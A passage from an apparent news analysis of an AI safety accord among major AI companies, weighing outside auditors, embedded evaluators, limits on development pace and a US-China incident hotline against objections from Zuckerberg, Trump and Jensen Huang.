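For Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, these dates appear to be the most concrete result of the September discussions. They commit Hassabis's and Musk's companies to more oversight, but not to the slower pace the two men endorsed on 12 September. Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. An outside auditor is a start, but a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that visits twice a year and sees only what the company chooses to show it.

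Amodei's other two steps have advanced less. The companies have announced no limit on the rate of progress, and Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation, so the five principles have little chance of becoming law soon unless Trump changes his mind. On coordination with China, Amodei welcomed the White House's efforts to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help the two countries respond to an emergency, but it wouldn't let either verify how fast the other is developing AI.

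### Those who oppose slowing down

Some signers of the accord don't think AI should slow down at all. Semafor reported that Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with the July letter's call for pacing. He argued that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions" and was surprised to find the public discussion "so filled with doom". At the White House in September, he called the accord "a start", but he could sign it without changing his view on pace.

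Zuckerberg is mainly arguing about who should have powerful AI, a separate question from how fast companies should build it. A developer could improve its models slowly and release them to everyone, or race ahead and keep the results to itself. The two questions become linked if only a few companies can afford the evaluators, tests and waiting periods. That would be a reason to apply the rules only to frontier models, as Amodei proposes, but it wouldn't justify letting the largest developers avoid them.

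Trump raised a more practical objection to outside scrutiny, telling reporters that it was "very hard" for anyone to come and "get into these models" because they were so complex. That complexity is a good argument against brief inspections but a weaker one against embedded evaluators, who would have months to learn how a company works.

Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells the chips that a cap on computing would leave idle, went further than either of them. He said after the White House meeting that there was "no conflict between innovation, technology and safety", according to Duball. But OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's delayed training run suggest that companies sometimes do have to slow down to be safe.
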